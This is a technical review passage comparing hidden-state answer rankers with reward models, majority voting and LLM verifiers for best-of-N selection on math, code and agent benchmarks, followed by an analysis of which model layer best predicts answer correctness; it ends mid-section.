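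| Generator and task | First sample (%) | Beam search (%) | Listwise ranker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 25.1 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 41.9 | 42.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, xLAM | 10.6 | 27.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 68.7 | 67.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 75.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, beam search alone gained 15.2 points on MATH and 16.4 on xLAM, compared with the ranker's 21.2 and 22.0. Most of the ranker's gain on both therefore came from avoiding errors caused by noisy sampling. On MBPP, beam search hardly helped, so noisy sampling does not seem to explain the ranker's gain of more than 12 points. The Qwen generators lost much less accuracy at high temperature, so their results better show what the ranker adds. With them, it beat beam search on MATH by 6.9 and 3.0 points.

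The ranker and the reward models all chose from the same candidates, so the high temperature does not directly favor the ranker. It could still make the methods look more alike than they are. If many candidates are garbled, any scorer that avoids them will gain a lot, and little of the final accuracy will depend on telling a correct solution from a plausible wrong one.

### Reward models trained on other answers

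Guo and colleagues reported much larger leads for SWIFT, but mostly over reward models that other groups had trained. They used six of these unchanged, all open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For a seventh baseline, they trained one of the six, Eurus-7B, further on the same answers as SWIFT. They tested each scorer with 4, 16 and 64 candidates from each of three generators (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B). The table gives averages over these nine settings, with 500 test questions per dataset.

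| Scorer | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 57.5 | 89.0 |
| Eurus-7B, trained further | 51.1 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 52.9 | 85.4 |
| Eurus-7B | 51.0 | 84.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 50.1 | 82.9 |
| Starling-7B | 46.7 | 77.2 |
| RLHFlow-8B | 51.1 | 75.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 49.8 | 70.6 |

SWIFT had the highest accuracy in all nine MATH settings. On GSM8K, it was first or tied for first in seven settings, and the further-trained Eurus-7B was first in the other two.

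The unchanged reward models had a disadvantage in training data, separate from any effect of reading text. SWIFT learned from 48,000 labelled answers by the same generator to the same kind of question, while the reward models had learned from other data. Guo and colleagues point out that four of the six were developed using MATH and GSM8K, so the questions were familiar, but the answers may not have been, which seems to matter. With 64 candidates on GSM8K, RLHFlow-8B matched SWIFT at 93.4% when choosing among Ministral-8B's answers, but reached only 60.0% when choosing among Llama-3.2-3B's, against 87.6% for SWIFT.

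The fair comparison is with the Eurus-7B that was also trained on the 48,000 labelled answers, since anyone who has those answers could use them to train either scorer. On GSM8K, this training narrowed the gap with SWIFT from 4.2 points to 0.6. On MATH, it raised Eurus-7B's average by only 0.1 points and left SWIFT 6.4 points ahead. That could mean hidden states make correctness easier to learn on harder problems, but the training was also light. Guo and colleagues used LoRA, citing limited resources, and gave its added matrices a rank of 4, which limits how much the model can change. Zhang and colleagues used a rank of 64, and the reward model they built from Llama-3.1-8B came within 1.2 points of their ranker on MATH. The light training may therefore explain more of SWIFT's lead on MATH than its use of hidden states does.

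Another result suggests how much of the scorer's accuracy comes from training on the generator's own answers. Guo and colleagues trained the same type of scorer on the generator's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token, instead of its hidden states. This version averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork-Reward-8B, the best of the unchanged reward models. A linear scorer trained on these answers can therefore match an 8-billion-parameter reward model even without the intermediate layers. Using the hidden states from all layers added another 4.7 points.

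The evidence for SWIFT is weaker on code. In CRUXEval-O, a model is given a short Python function and an input and has to predict the output. The first version of SWIFT, trained on 600 questions, averaged 50.4% over the nine settings, ahead of the further-trained Eurus-7B with 48.9% and Skywork-Reward-8B with 47.6%. The test set had only 200 questions, so the 1.5-point lead over Eurus-7B equals three questions. With Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork-Reward-8B was ahead of SWIFT at both 16 and 64 candidates.

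### Small text verifiers and a large process reward model

Li and Zhu compared HSRM with two text-based scorers, one small and one large. They trained the small one, EORM, a transformer with about 55 million parameters, on the same pools of candidates as HSRM. They used the large one, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, unchanged and took its score for the last step as the score of the whole solution. The generators were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which produced eight candidates per question with thinking switched off.

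HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and dataset. It came close to the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K but fell behind it on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and especially AIME. As the generator grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, HSRM's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 95.8% on GSM8K and from 9.1% to 21.7% on AIME. The AIME test set has only 70 problems. HSRM also had only 20 AIME problems to train on, which may partly explain its weakness there.

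They also tested HSRM against EORM with three Llama generators.

| Generator | Dataset | EORM (%) | HSRM (%) | Oracle accuracy with eight candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 40.3 | 48.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 75.1 | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 85.2 | 88.3 | 96.0 |
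| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 87.1 |

HSRM was more accurate than EORM in all six rows, by 3.1 to 8.1 points, but in every row it trailed the oracle by more than it led EORM. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 87.1% of questions, but HSRM selected a correct answer for only 56.8%.

Li and Zhu attribute HSRM's advantage to its input rather than its architecture. To test this, they trained a scorer of similar size (2.56 million parameters) on the raw text of the solutions. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, it reached 82.2% accuracy, against 86.3% for HSRM. Its within-question AUROC was 0.519, barely better than chance, so its accuracy was probably close to that of a random pick. A scorer that combined text with hidden states did no better than one that used hidden states alone.

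This experiment shows that hidden states are a much better starting point for a tiny scorer, but it can't show that they contain information the text lacks. Once the generator's weights are fixed, the text of the question and answer determines the hidden states, so any information about correctness in them is also in the text. Extracting it from text requires a capable language model. The text scorer began with random weights and had to learn both language and arithmetic from solutions to 500 problems, while HSRM started with the hidden states of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A reward model built from the generator would have been a fairer baseline, but Li and Zhu did not train one. EORM, though larger than the text scorer, is about 30 times smaller than the smallest Qwen3 generator.

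### Majority voting as a baseline

On questions with short answers, a ranker also has to beat majority voting, which needs no labels or access to hidden states. Guo and colleagues and Li and Zhu leave voting out of their main comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues report it only in an appendix. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, voting scored 44.9%, about the same as the large reward model and only 1.4 points below the listwise ranker. Voting improved on a single answer by 19.8 points, compared with 21.2 for the ranker.

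The ranker has a clearer advantage over voting where answers are hard to compare. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so voting scored 41.9% on MBPP, the same as taking the first answer. The listwise ranker scored 54.5%. On function calling, voting scored 24.6% and the ranker scored 32.6%.

Yu and colleagues compared TrajSelector with majority voting and seven reward models on harder mathematics. The reward models had about 7 billion parameters each and were used unchanged. Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, generated answers to 260 questions from six sets of competition problems. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly in total across the six sets.

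| Candidates | TrajSelector | Majority voting | Best of seven reward models | At least one candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 111 | 113 | 131 |
| 10 | 124 | 108 | 113 | 148 |
| 16 | 130 | 122 | 122 | 161 |
| 32 | 137 | 124 | 127 | 168 |
| 48 | 143 | 130 | 130 | 171 |
| 64 | 150 | 144 | 136 | 183 |

TrajSelector beat every baseline at every number of candidates. It led majority voting by 13 questions with 32 candidates and by 6 with 64. Yu and colleagues average the percentage scores of the six sets, which gives leads of 4.6 and 2.3 points. These are small numbers of questions, and voting scores were erratic, falling by 3 questions between 5 and 10 candidates and rising by 14 between 48 and 64. TrajSelector's consistent lead is therefore better evidence than the result at any single number of candidates.

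Results with other generators also favor TrajSelector, but in one case by less than the paper suggests. For Qwen3-14B with 32 candidates, Yu and colleagues list an average of 67.9% for TrajSelector and 60.3% for voting. But the scores they list for TrajSelector on the individual sets average 62.3%, so its lead was about two points instead of nearly eight. It answered 145 questions correctly in total, compared with 142 for voting. With Qwen3-4B, the totals were 137 and 130.

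One of the seven reward models was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had beaten HSRM on hard problems. Here, choosing among 32 candidates, it got only 119 questions right, 18 fewer than TrajSelector and 5 fewer than voting. The most likely reason is that it had to score a thinking model's outputs, which are long and full of abandoned attempts, instead of ordinary worked solutions. TrajSelector had trained on about 133,700 such outputs from the same generator, and its scorer is hundreds of times larger than HSRM. Yu and colleagues also limited each response to 10,000 tokens, which may have cut off long attempts at hard problems. A scorer trained under the same limit could learn to avoid unfinished responses.

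Liang and colleagues sampled 64 candidates per question, used CLUE to find the 16 closest to its average correct solution, and took a majority vote among those 16. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2024, this raised accuracy from 56.7% for an ordinary majority vote to 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30. They also tried votes among the top 4 and the top 8, which gave the method more than one chance to produce a high score.

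Liang and colleagues did not compare CLUE with a trained reward model. Their text-based baseline was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, prompted to judge individual solutions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's solutions to AIME 2024, CLUE classified 80.9% correctly. GPT-4o classified 58.6% correctly when given only the part after the thinking and 47.5% when given everything. With the stronger Polaris-4B as the generator, the two were nearly equal, at 81.1% for CLUE and 80.1% for GPT-4o. The reported error rates imply that about 78% of Polaris-4B's solutions were right, so calling every solution correct would have scored almost as well. All of these figures pool solutions to different problems, so they do not measure how well CLUE chooses among answers to the same problem.

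### More candidates and more chances for error

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score. Adding candidates raises the chance that at least one is right, but also the chance that the scorer greatly overrates a wrong one. With enough candidates, the second effect can outweigh the first.

A simple model shows how a rare scoring error can reduce accuracy as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each candidate is independently right with probability p and, with probability q, is a wrong answer of a type the scorer always ranks first. The scorer ranks all other candidates perfectly. It returns a right answer only if no candidate is of the overrated type and at least one is right, which has probability (1 − q)^N − (1 − q − p)^N for N candidates. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, accuracy rises from 50% for one candidate to 87% for four, then falls to 72% for 16 and 27% for 64.

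Guo and colleagues found a smaller but still large decline in practice. They used Eurus-7B to choose among Ministral-8B's answers to AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five answer options. Its accuracy was 48.4% with 4 candidates, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. Guessing would give 20%. They do not identify the type of answer that Eurus-7B overrated, but it may have been answers in the wrong format. They told Ministral-8B in the prompt that an answer without a boxed letter at the end would count as wrong. A reward model that isn't given this rule might score a well-explained solution highly even if it breaks the rule.

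Several other reward models got worse with more candidates, while SWIFT mostly improved.

| Scorer | Generator and dataset | 1 candidate (%) | 4 (%) | 16 (%) | 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| SWIFT | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 53.0 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| Starling-7B | Ministral-8B, MATH | 51.0 | 53.8 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| SWIFT | Ministral-8B, MATH | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
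| SWIFT | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |

With 64 candidates, Math-Shepherd-7B and Starling-7B did worse than taking a single answer at random. SWIFT may have done better because it was trained on the generator's own labelled answers, rather than because it uses hidden states. A scorer trained this way can learn to give low scores to the wrong answers that this generator tends to produce. After further training, Eurus-7B also improved with more candidates. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 79.2% with 4 candidates to 86.8% with 64, almost the same as SWIFT's.

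Hidden-state rankers still gain little from large pools in some settings. Li and Zhu found that going from 8 to 64 candidates improved HSRM by only 0.0 to 1.2 points across four generators and two datasets. They suggest that accuracy was already close to the oracle in many of these cases. That would not explain the results for the Llama generators on MATH-500, where HSRM was about 30 points below the oracle with eight candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that Language Ranker improved on all three tasks with more candidates, and TrajSelector improved up to 64. All of these pools are smaller than the 400 or so candidates at which the 2021 verifier of Cobbe and colleagues peaked, so hidden-state rankers could also get worse with larger pools.

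### Combining a ranker with a reward model

One scorer may give a low score to a wrong answer that another scores highly. Guo and colleagues therefore combined the first version of SWIFT with each of four reward models, in two ways.

- In rank selection, each scorer ranks all the candidates, and each candidate keeps the worse of its two ranks. The method returns the candidate whose worse rank is best. A candidate that comes first with one scorer and sixth with the other loses to one that comes third and second.
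- In scaled averaging, each scorer's lowest score for the question becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, with the rest in proportion. The method returns the candidate with the highest average.

Rank selection protects better against the errors described above than scaled averaging does, because a candidate can win only if neither scorer ranks it low. In scaled averaging, a very high score from one scorer can make up for a mediocre score from the other.

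Averaged over generators, combining SWIFT with a reward model could improve on a single scorer on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, particularly with many candidates. There was no significant gain on MATH, which Guo and colleagues attribute to SWIFT's large lead over the reward models there. These results fit the idea that the two scorers make different mistakes, but only when both are reasonably accurate. The combination loses the main advantage of a hidden-state ranker, since the reward model still has to process every candidate. It makes sense for someone who already runs a reward model and wants to select better answers.

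### Text-reading verifiers in 2026

The text-based baselines in these comparisons are mostly models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger methods now use a large general-purpose language model as the verifier, without training it for that role. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied one to agents, which are language models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files. Each candidate is the full record of an agent's attempt.

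Kwok and colleagues' verifier reads the task and two attempts and scores each attempt on a 20-level scale. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable score, so two attempts often tie. They instead average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the verifier gives to each. If the verifier gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and the other a 50% chance of each, an ordinary judge can score both as 5, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.5. In a test on one pair of attempts at a database task, a five-level judge tied the attempts in 88 of 100 runs and scored the correct one higher in 12. With averaging on the 20-level scale, the verifier scored the correct attempt higher in 77 runs and the wrong one higher in 23.

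They repeat each evaluation eight times for each of three criteria, and a tournament of paired comparisons decides the winner. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the method improved results on three sets of agent tasks:

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average single attempt (%) | Chosen attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks) | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
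| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 1 from each of three models | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| MedAgentBench (patient-record tasks) | 5 from Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 |

Oracle accuracy was 92.1% on Terminal-Bench V2 and 84.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, so the verifier achieved 38% and 25% of the possible improvement, respectively. On SWE-Bench Verified, the verifier scored 1.4 points higher than the best of the three generators, which scored 76.8% on its own.

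Kwok and colleagues include no hidden-state ranker in their main experiments. Adding one would be difficult because outsiders cannot access the hidden states of GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. The candidates for SWE-Bench Verified also come from three models whose hidden states have different dimensions and meanings, so a ranker trained on one model's hidden states could not score the other models' candidates.

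None of the five groups has made a comparison on open models, though one would be possible. HSRM appeared in August 2026, a month after *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, and Li and Zhu compared it only with EORM and a process reward model from 2025. The evidence that small rankers can perform about as well as text-based scorers therefore covers only reward models of up to 32 billion parameters, on tasks much shorter than agent tasks. It does not show how small rankers would compare with a strong general-purpose model that reads each candidate many times.

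## Which layer works best

For rankers that use a single layer, several groups recommend one somewhat past the middle. Zhang and colleagues chose a relative depth of 0.6 for Language Ranker after training it at four depths. The table gives its accuracy on 1,000 MATH test questions.

| Generator and ranker | Depth 0.1 (%) | 0.3 (%) | 0.6 (%) | 1.0, the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, listwise | 41.2 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 44.9 |
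| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise | 40.6 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, listwise | 70.6 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pointwise | 71.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

In every row, 0.6 comes first, followed by the last layer, then 0.3, then 0.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the final layers are too closely fitted to predicting the next token. But checking whether the gap is real should come before looking for a reason.

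### The gap compared with the noise

For the listwise ranker on Llama-3.1-8B, depth 0.6 beats the last layer by 1.4 points. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.6 points for p = 0.46 and n = 1,000. A different set of 1,000 questions could therefore easily have moved either score by more than the gap between them. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times as large, about 2.2 points.

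The rankers' errors are not independent, because both rankers were tested on the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap. A paired test therefore uses only the questions that exactly one ranker gets right, to check whether the split between the rankers is more uneven than chance would explain. A gap of 1.4 points is a lead of 14 questions, but its strength as evidence depends on how many questions exactly one ranker got right.

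| Questions that exactly one ranker gets right | Only with depth 0.6 | Only with the last layer | Chance of a lead this large, in either direction, if the layers are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 4% |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 19% |
| 200 | 107 | 93 | 36% |

Zhang and colleagues do not report this number, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap is due to chance, though other details in their paper help a little. Luck in training is an unlikely explanation, because the listwise ranker's accuracy never fell below 45.7% under any training settings they used, and the last layer reached only 44.9%. The gap also has the same sign in all four rows, at 1.2 to 1.8 points, but the rows are not independent tests because they share the same questions and each pair shares a generator. The paper reports no separate validation questions, so they seem to have chosen the 0.6 depth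 using the test questions, which slightly inflates the winning depth's score.

The results show a disadvantage more clearly for very early layers than for the last layer. Depth 0.1 scores 3.8 to 5.2 points below depth 0.6, a gap of about two standard errors even without pairing. The last layer's disadvantage is plausible but small. The results also don't establish that 0.6 is the best depth, because Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.6 and 1.0, and a layer at 0.8 might have done as well or better.

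### Evidence for a peak past the middle

Xi and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of two generators, Qwen3-14B with 40 layers and Ministral-3-8B with 34. The probes used the hidden state just before the final answer begins, and the training questions were factual ones from TriviaQA. Pooled AUROC and calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual share of correct answers, were both best across roughly layers 21 to 27 of Qwen and 20 to 24 of Ministral. They put this plateau at 60 to 65% depth, but those layers span 53 to 68% of Qwen's depth and 59 to 71% of Ministral's. On three other sets of factual questions, the probes got worse toward the output, which is a reason to avoid the last layers if a probe will face questions unlike its training data.

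The choice of layer was similar for long mathematical solutions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether the final answer would be correct. They used AUROC to choose layers 23 and 24 of 36 for both models, at depths of 0.64 and 0.67. They point out that a problem's difficulty also predicts whether the answer is correct, so this AUROC may partly reflect how well each layer identifies easy problems.

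Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claim in *Correctness Is a Direction* that there is a universal best depth. Their main test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so they scored the printed options rather than answers sampled from the model. On 50 questions, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong options, then scored each new option by how far its hidden state points in that direction. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they report best depths between 56 and 70%.

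That range is limited evidence of where the best layer lies, because the experiments covered only seven nominal depths, from 0.60 to 0.90, and could not have detected a peak in the first half of the network. The 56% figure comes from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so the 0.60 setting rounds down to layer 9. That was the lowest layer tested, so the true peak might be lower.

The best depth might also be higher, because the paper reports better scores at 0.75 than at the selected depths. Llama-3.2-1B scored 44.7% at its selected layer but 53.2% with the same method at a depth of 0.75. Gemma-2-2B scored 66.5% at its selected depth of 0.70 and 67.8% at 0.75 in another experiment. Armstrong and colleagues chose layers on a separate validation split, which is good practice, but these figures suggest that the choice was unstable. The results are consistent with a broad range of good layers somewhere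 past the middle and give little support for a sharp optimum at 0.65 or 0.70.

### Flat curves

The same study by Xi and colleagues also shows that how much the layer matters depends on the measure. When they used the Qwen probes to pick answers, accuracy hardly depended on the layer. On TriviaQA, it ranged from 74.8% to 77.8% over all 40 layers, and layer 27 was best. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, it ranged from 43.1% to 47.1%, and layer 23 was best.

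Chance could produce ranges of this size. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of one TriviaQA score is about 1.4 points. If all 40 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst would typically differ by nearly 6 points. The actual range of 3 points is smaller, presumably because neighboring layers pick many of the same answers. The curve may also be flat because the probe did little better at any layer than choosing an answer at random, which was right 72.9% of the time on TriviaQA and 44.0% on NQ-open.

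Guo and colleagues found an even flatter curve in an experiment they ran before designing SWIFT. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a MATH solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and used a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. In cross-validation, accuracy on held-out solutions was about 80% at every layer. The experiment pooled 3,000 instances, so the classifier could have reached 80% partly by telling easy problems from hard ones, which may work as well with an early layer as with a late one.

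In an experiment on reinforcement learning rather than answer ranking, the first layer predicted almost as well as the best one. Reinforcement learning needs an estimate of the reward a model can expect, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) produces one by fitting a linear model to hidden states of Qwen3-4B, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning. The correlation between estimate and target was 0.807 at layer 1 and peaked at 0.834 at layer 19. Layer 1 has had only one round of attention, so it probably holds little beyond the wording and format of the text. Its high correlation suggests that these surface features predict much of the expected reward.

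The best layer also depended on the measure. Correlation was highest at layer 19 of 36 (depth 0.53), but mean absolute error was lowest at layer 33 (depth 0.92). Averaging over five tokens instead of ten lowered the correlation at layer 19 by 0.012, nearly half the difference in correlation between layers 1 and 19.

### Results that favor the upper layers

HSRM uses the last layer by default. Li and Zhu tested that choice on GSM8K with their four Qwen3 generators, training the ranker three times at each layer they tried. They measured best-of-8 accuracy and within-question AUROC. Many layers worked, but the best results generally came from the upper part of the network. The last layer was competitive, but in several cases a layer just below it did as well or better.

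They then joined the last four layers into one longer input, using Qwen3-1.7B as the generator.

| Hidden states used | Accuracy, last layer (%) | Accuracy, last four layers (%) | Within-question AUROC, last layer | Within-question AUROC, last four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token only | 86.1 | 86.3 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| End of every step | 86.3 | 86.9 | 0.714 | 0.724 |

The gains in accuracy are smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, so the AUROC results are more informative. For a ranker that uses only the final token, adding three layers raised AUROC as much as adding all the earlier steps. Adding both helped only a little more, so the extra layers and earlier steps seem to provide much of the same information. The four-layer version also has more parameters (3.69 million instead of 2.12 million), although Li and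 Zhu found elsewhere that the ranker's size mattered little.

SWIFT is almost as accurate on average when trained on four layers as when trained on all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues compared the full version with one trained only on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32, at depths of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Averaged over three mathematics datasets and three numbers of candidates, accuracy was 74.6% with all layers and 74.5% with four. With 64 candidates, using four layers lowered accuracy on MATH from 62.6% to 60.0%, the largest loss, but raised it on GSM8K from 90.6% to 92.0%. The comparison does not show which of the four layers matters most, since they include both a middle layer and the last one.

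The best layer may depend on the property being ranked, and work on properties other than correctness points to late layers more strongly. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), hidden states of responses with the same human preference label (preferred or rejected) were more similar to each other than states with different labels, and the difference grew with depth. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a small model's hidden states to choose which answers to train it on. In mathematics, results with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B improved with depth and were best at the last layer. The method's score partly reflects how well the small model predicts an answer's tokens, and the model makes those predictions from its last layer.

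### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The sweeps differ in several ways at once.

| Sweep | Generators | Task | Measure | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Selection accuracy | 0.6, out of four depths |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-8B | Factual questions | Calibration, pooled AUROC | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Factual questions | Selection accuracy | Nearly flat |
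| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Mathematics, long reasoning | AUROC for a correct final answer | 0.64 to 0.67 (layers chosen) |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Five models, 1B to 8B | Multiple-choice science | Selection accuracy | 0.56 to 0.70, with nothing lower tested |
| Li and Zhu | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | Grade-school mathematics | Selection accuracy, within-question AUROC | Upper layers |
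| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Pooled classification accuracy | Flat |
| *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* | Qwen3-4B | Estimating expected reward | Correlation, absolute error | 0.53 or 0.92, nearly flat |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Language Ranker did best at 0.6 of the model's depth and HSRM did best in the upper layers, but Language Ranker was never tried on the layers just below the last one, where HSRM did well. Both results are consistent with performance that rises through the early layers, levels off past the middle, and drops slightly or not at all at the very end. Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of metric. The Qwen probes of Xi and colleagues showed a clear plateau across layers in calibration and pooled AUROC, but almost none in selection accuracy.

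The remaining explanations are conjecture, because no group compared these designs by changing one factor at a time. The task may matter, since recalling a fact and checking a calculation could leave their clearest traces at different depths. The generator family is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Subhnil and colleagues and Li and Zhu both used Qwen3 models on mathematics but favored different depths. However, their solutions differed because Subhnil and colleagues had the models think at length before answering, while Li and Zhu switched thinking off.

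Token position may also explain the dip in Language Ranker, which uses only the final token of each answer. The last layer's vector is one matrix multiplication away from the scores for the next token. At the end of an answer, the next token is nearly always the end marker, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the last layer may have dropped information that isn't needed to predict it. But HSRM reached 86.1% using only the last layer's vector at the final token, so any such loss cannot be severe on easy problems.

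The ranker's size may also affect which layer works best. HSRM's nonlinear encoder might recover information from the last layer that a linear probe would miss. If so, performance should drop more at the last layer for linear probes than for HSRM on the same answers. Running both on one set of saved hidden states would test this and separate the effect of the ranker from that of the generator and task.

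### How to choose a layer

Because the curves are so flat, a published figure such as 0.6 is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't replace a sweep over layers on the specific generator and task. The generator computes every layer anyway, so one round of sampling supplies the hidden states for the whole sweep.

All candidate answers to a question should go in the same set, whether training, validation or test. Otherwise a ranker can learn during training which questions are easy, and this can inflate its validation score. The layer should be chosen using the validation questions, with the test questions used only once, for the final measurement.

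Within-question AUROC is the best measure for choosing a layer. Pooled AUROC can be high for a layer that merely separates easy questions from hard ones. Selection accuracy directly measures how often the chosen answer is correct, but it is noisy because each question adds only one success or failure. If four of eight candidates are correct, within-question AUROC uses 16 comparisons between a right and a wrong answer for that question. Training several times at each layer shows how much of the variation across layers is due to chance. When neighboring layers perform equally well, one from the middle of that range is a safer choice than a single layer that scores well above its neighbors.

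Detecting a small difference between layers takes more questions than most of these studies used. Suppose two layers differ by 1.4 points and, on 10% of questions, exactly one of them gives a right answer. A paired test would need about 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. MATH is large enough, with 12,500 problems, but AIME is far too small.

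A layer chosen on one kind of data may not be the best for another. Xi and colleagues used only TriviaQA validation questions and chose layers at depths of 60.0% in Qwen and 58.8% in Ministral. For each generator, 40 combinations of layer and other settings performed almost equally well on those questions. But on EntityQuestions, another factual dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 1.4 points for the chosen Qwen probe and 7.9 for the worst of the 40. Sampling settings can also change the choice. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 moved the selected Ministral layer from 20 to 24.

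Anyone who publishes a ranker should report its performance at every layer, with the uncertainty of the differences between layers, because reporting only the best layer doesn't show whether its neighbors were just as good. To estimate that uncertainty, one can repeatedly resample the questions with replacement and recompute the gap between two layers each time. If performance is similar across layers, concatenating the hidden states of a few layers spread over the second half of the network avoids having to choose one, but makes the ranker's input longer.

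## Why middle layers can hold more usable information

When a layer past the middle does beat the last one, the usual explanation, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that the last layer is too specialized for predicting the next token. Researchers have tested some steps of this argument much more thoroughly than others.

### The argument from next-token prediction

A transformer uses the hidden state at each position to predict the next token, and attention at later positions uses it as context. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore splits the training signal at each position into the part from the error on the next token and the part from the errors on all later tokens.

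Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so later positions never read the last layer's output. That output is used only to score the next token. Training therefore rewards middle layers for storing information that later tokens will need, but doesn't reward the last layer for keeping it. If the correctness of the whole answer has little bearing on the next token, the last layers can overwrite information about correctness or add much stronger signals on top of it. A probe would then find that information more easily in the middle layers.

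Information can help predict later tokens without helping predict the next one. Suppose a source repeats a pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both situations, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first situation and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A last layer that treats the two situations as identical can therefore still predict the next token as well as possible.

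In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources like this one and used linear regression to recover what an ideal observer would know. As the argument predicts, regression on the last layer recovered this knowledge when the source's situations could be told apart by their next-token predictions, but not when many situations shared a prediction. In the second case, no other single layer was enough either, and the regression succeeded only when it used all layers together. The result is therefore evidence that information is lost at the end of the network, but not that a middle layer is best. The sources were also tiny, with at most five internal states and three kinds of token.

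*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) found a similar loss in models trained on web text. Kim used a linear probe to identify the previous token at each position. In a 12-layer transformer, the probe's error (negative log-likelihood) rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. Kim also trained models with two stacks of layers, one to store context and one to predict. With 12 layers in each stack, the probe's error at the last layer was 2.03 in the storage stack and 4.45 in the prediction stack.

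This is the best evidence for the argument, because it separates the effect of being the last layer from the effect of having to predict the next token. But the identity of the previous token is much simpler than the correctness of an answer, and Kim's largest models had only 327 million parameters outside their embeddings. The loss of information in the ordinary transformer also came after a depth of 0.83, so it could explain a drop at the end of a network, but not why a layer at 0.6 would beat one at 0.8.

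### How computation changes with depth

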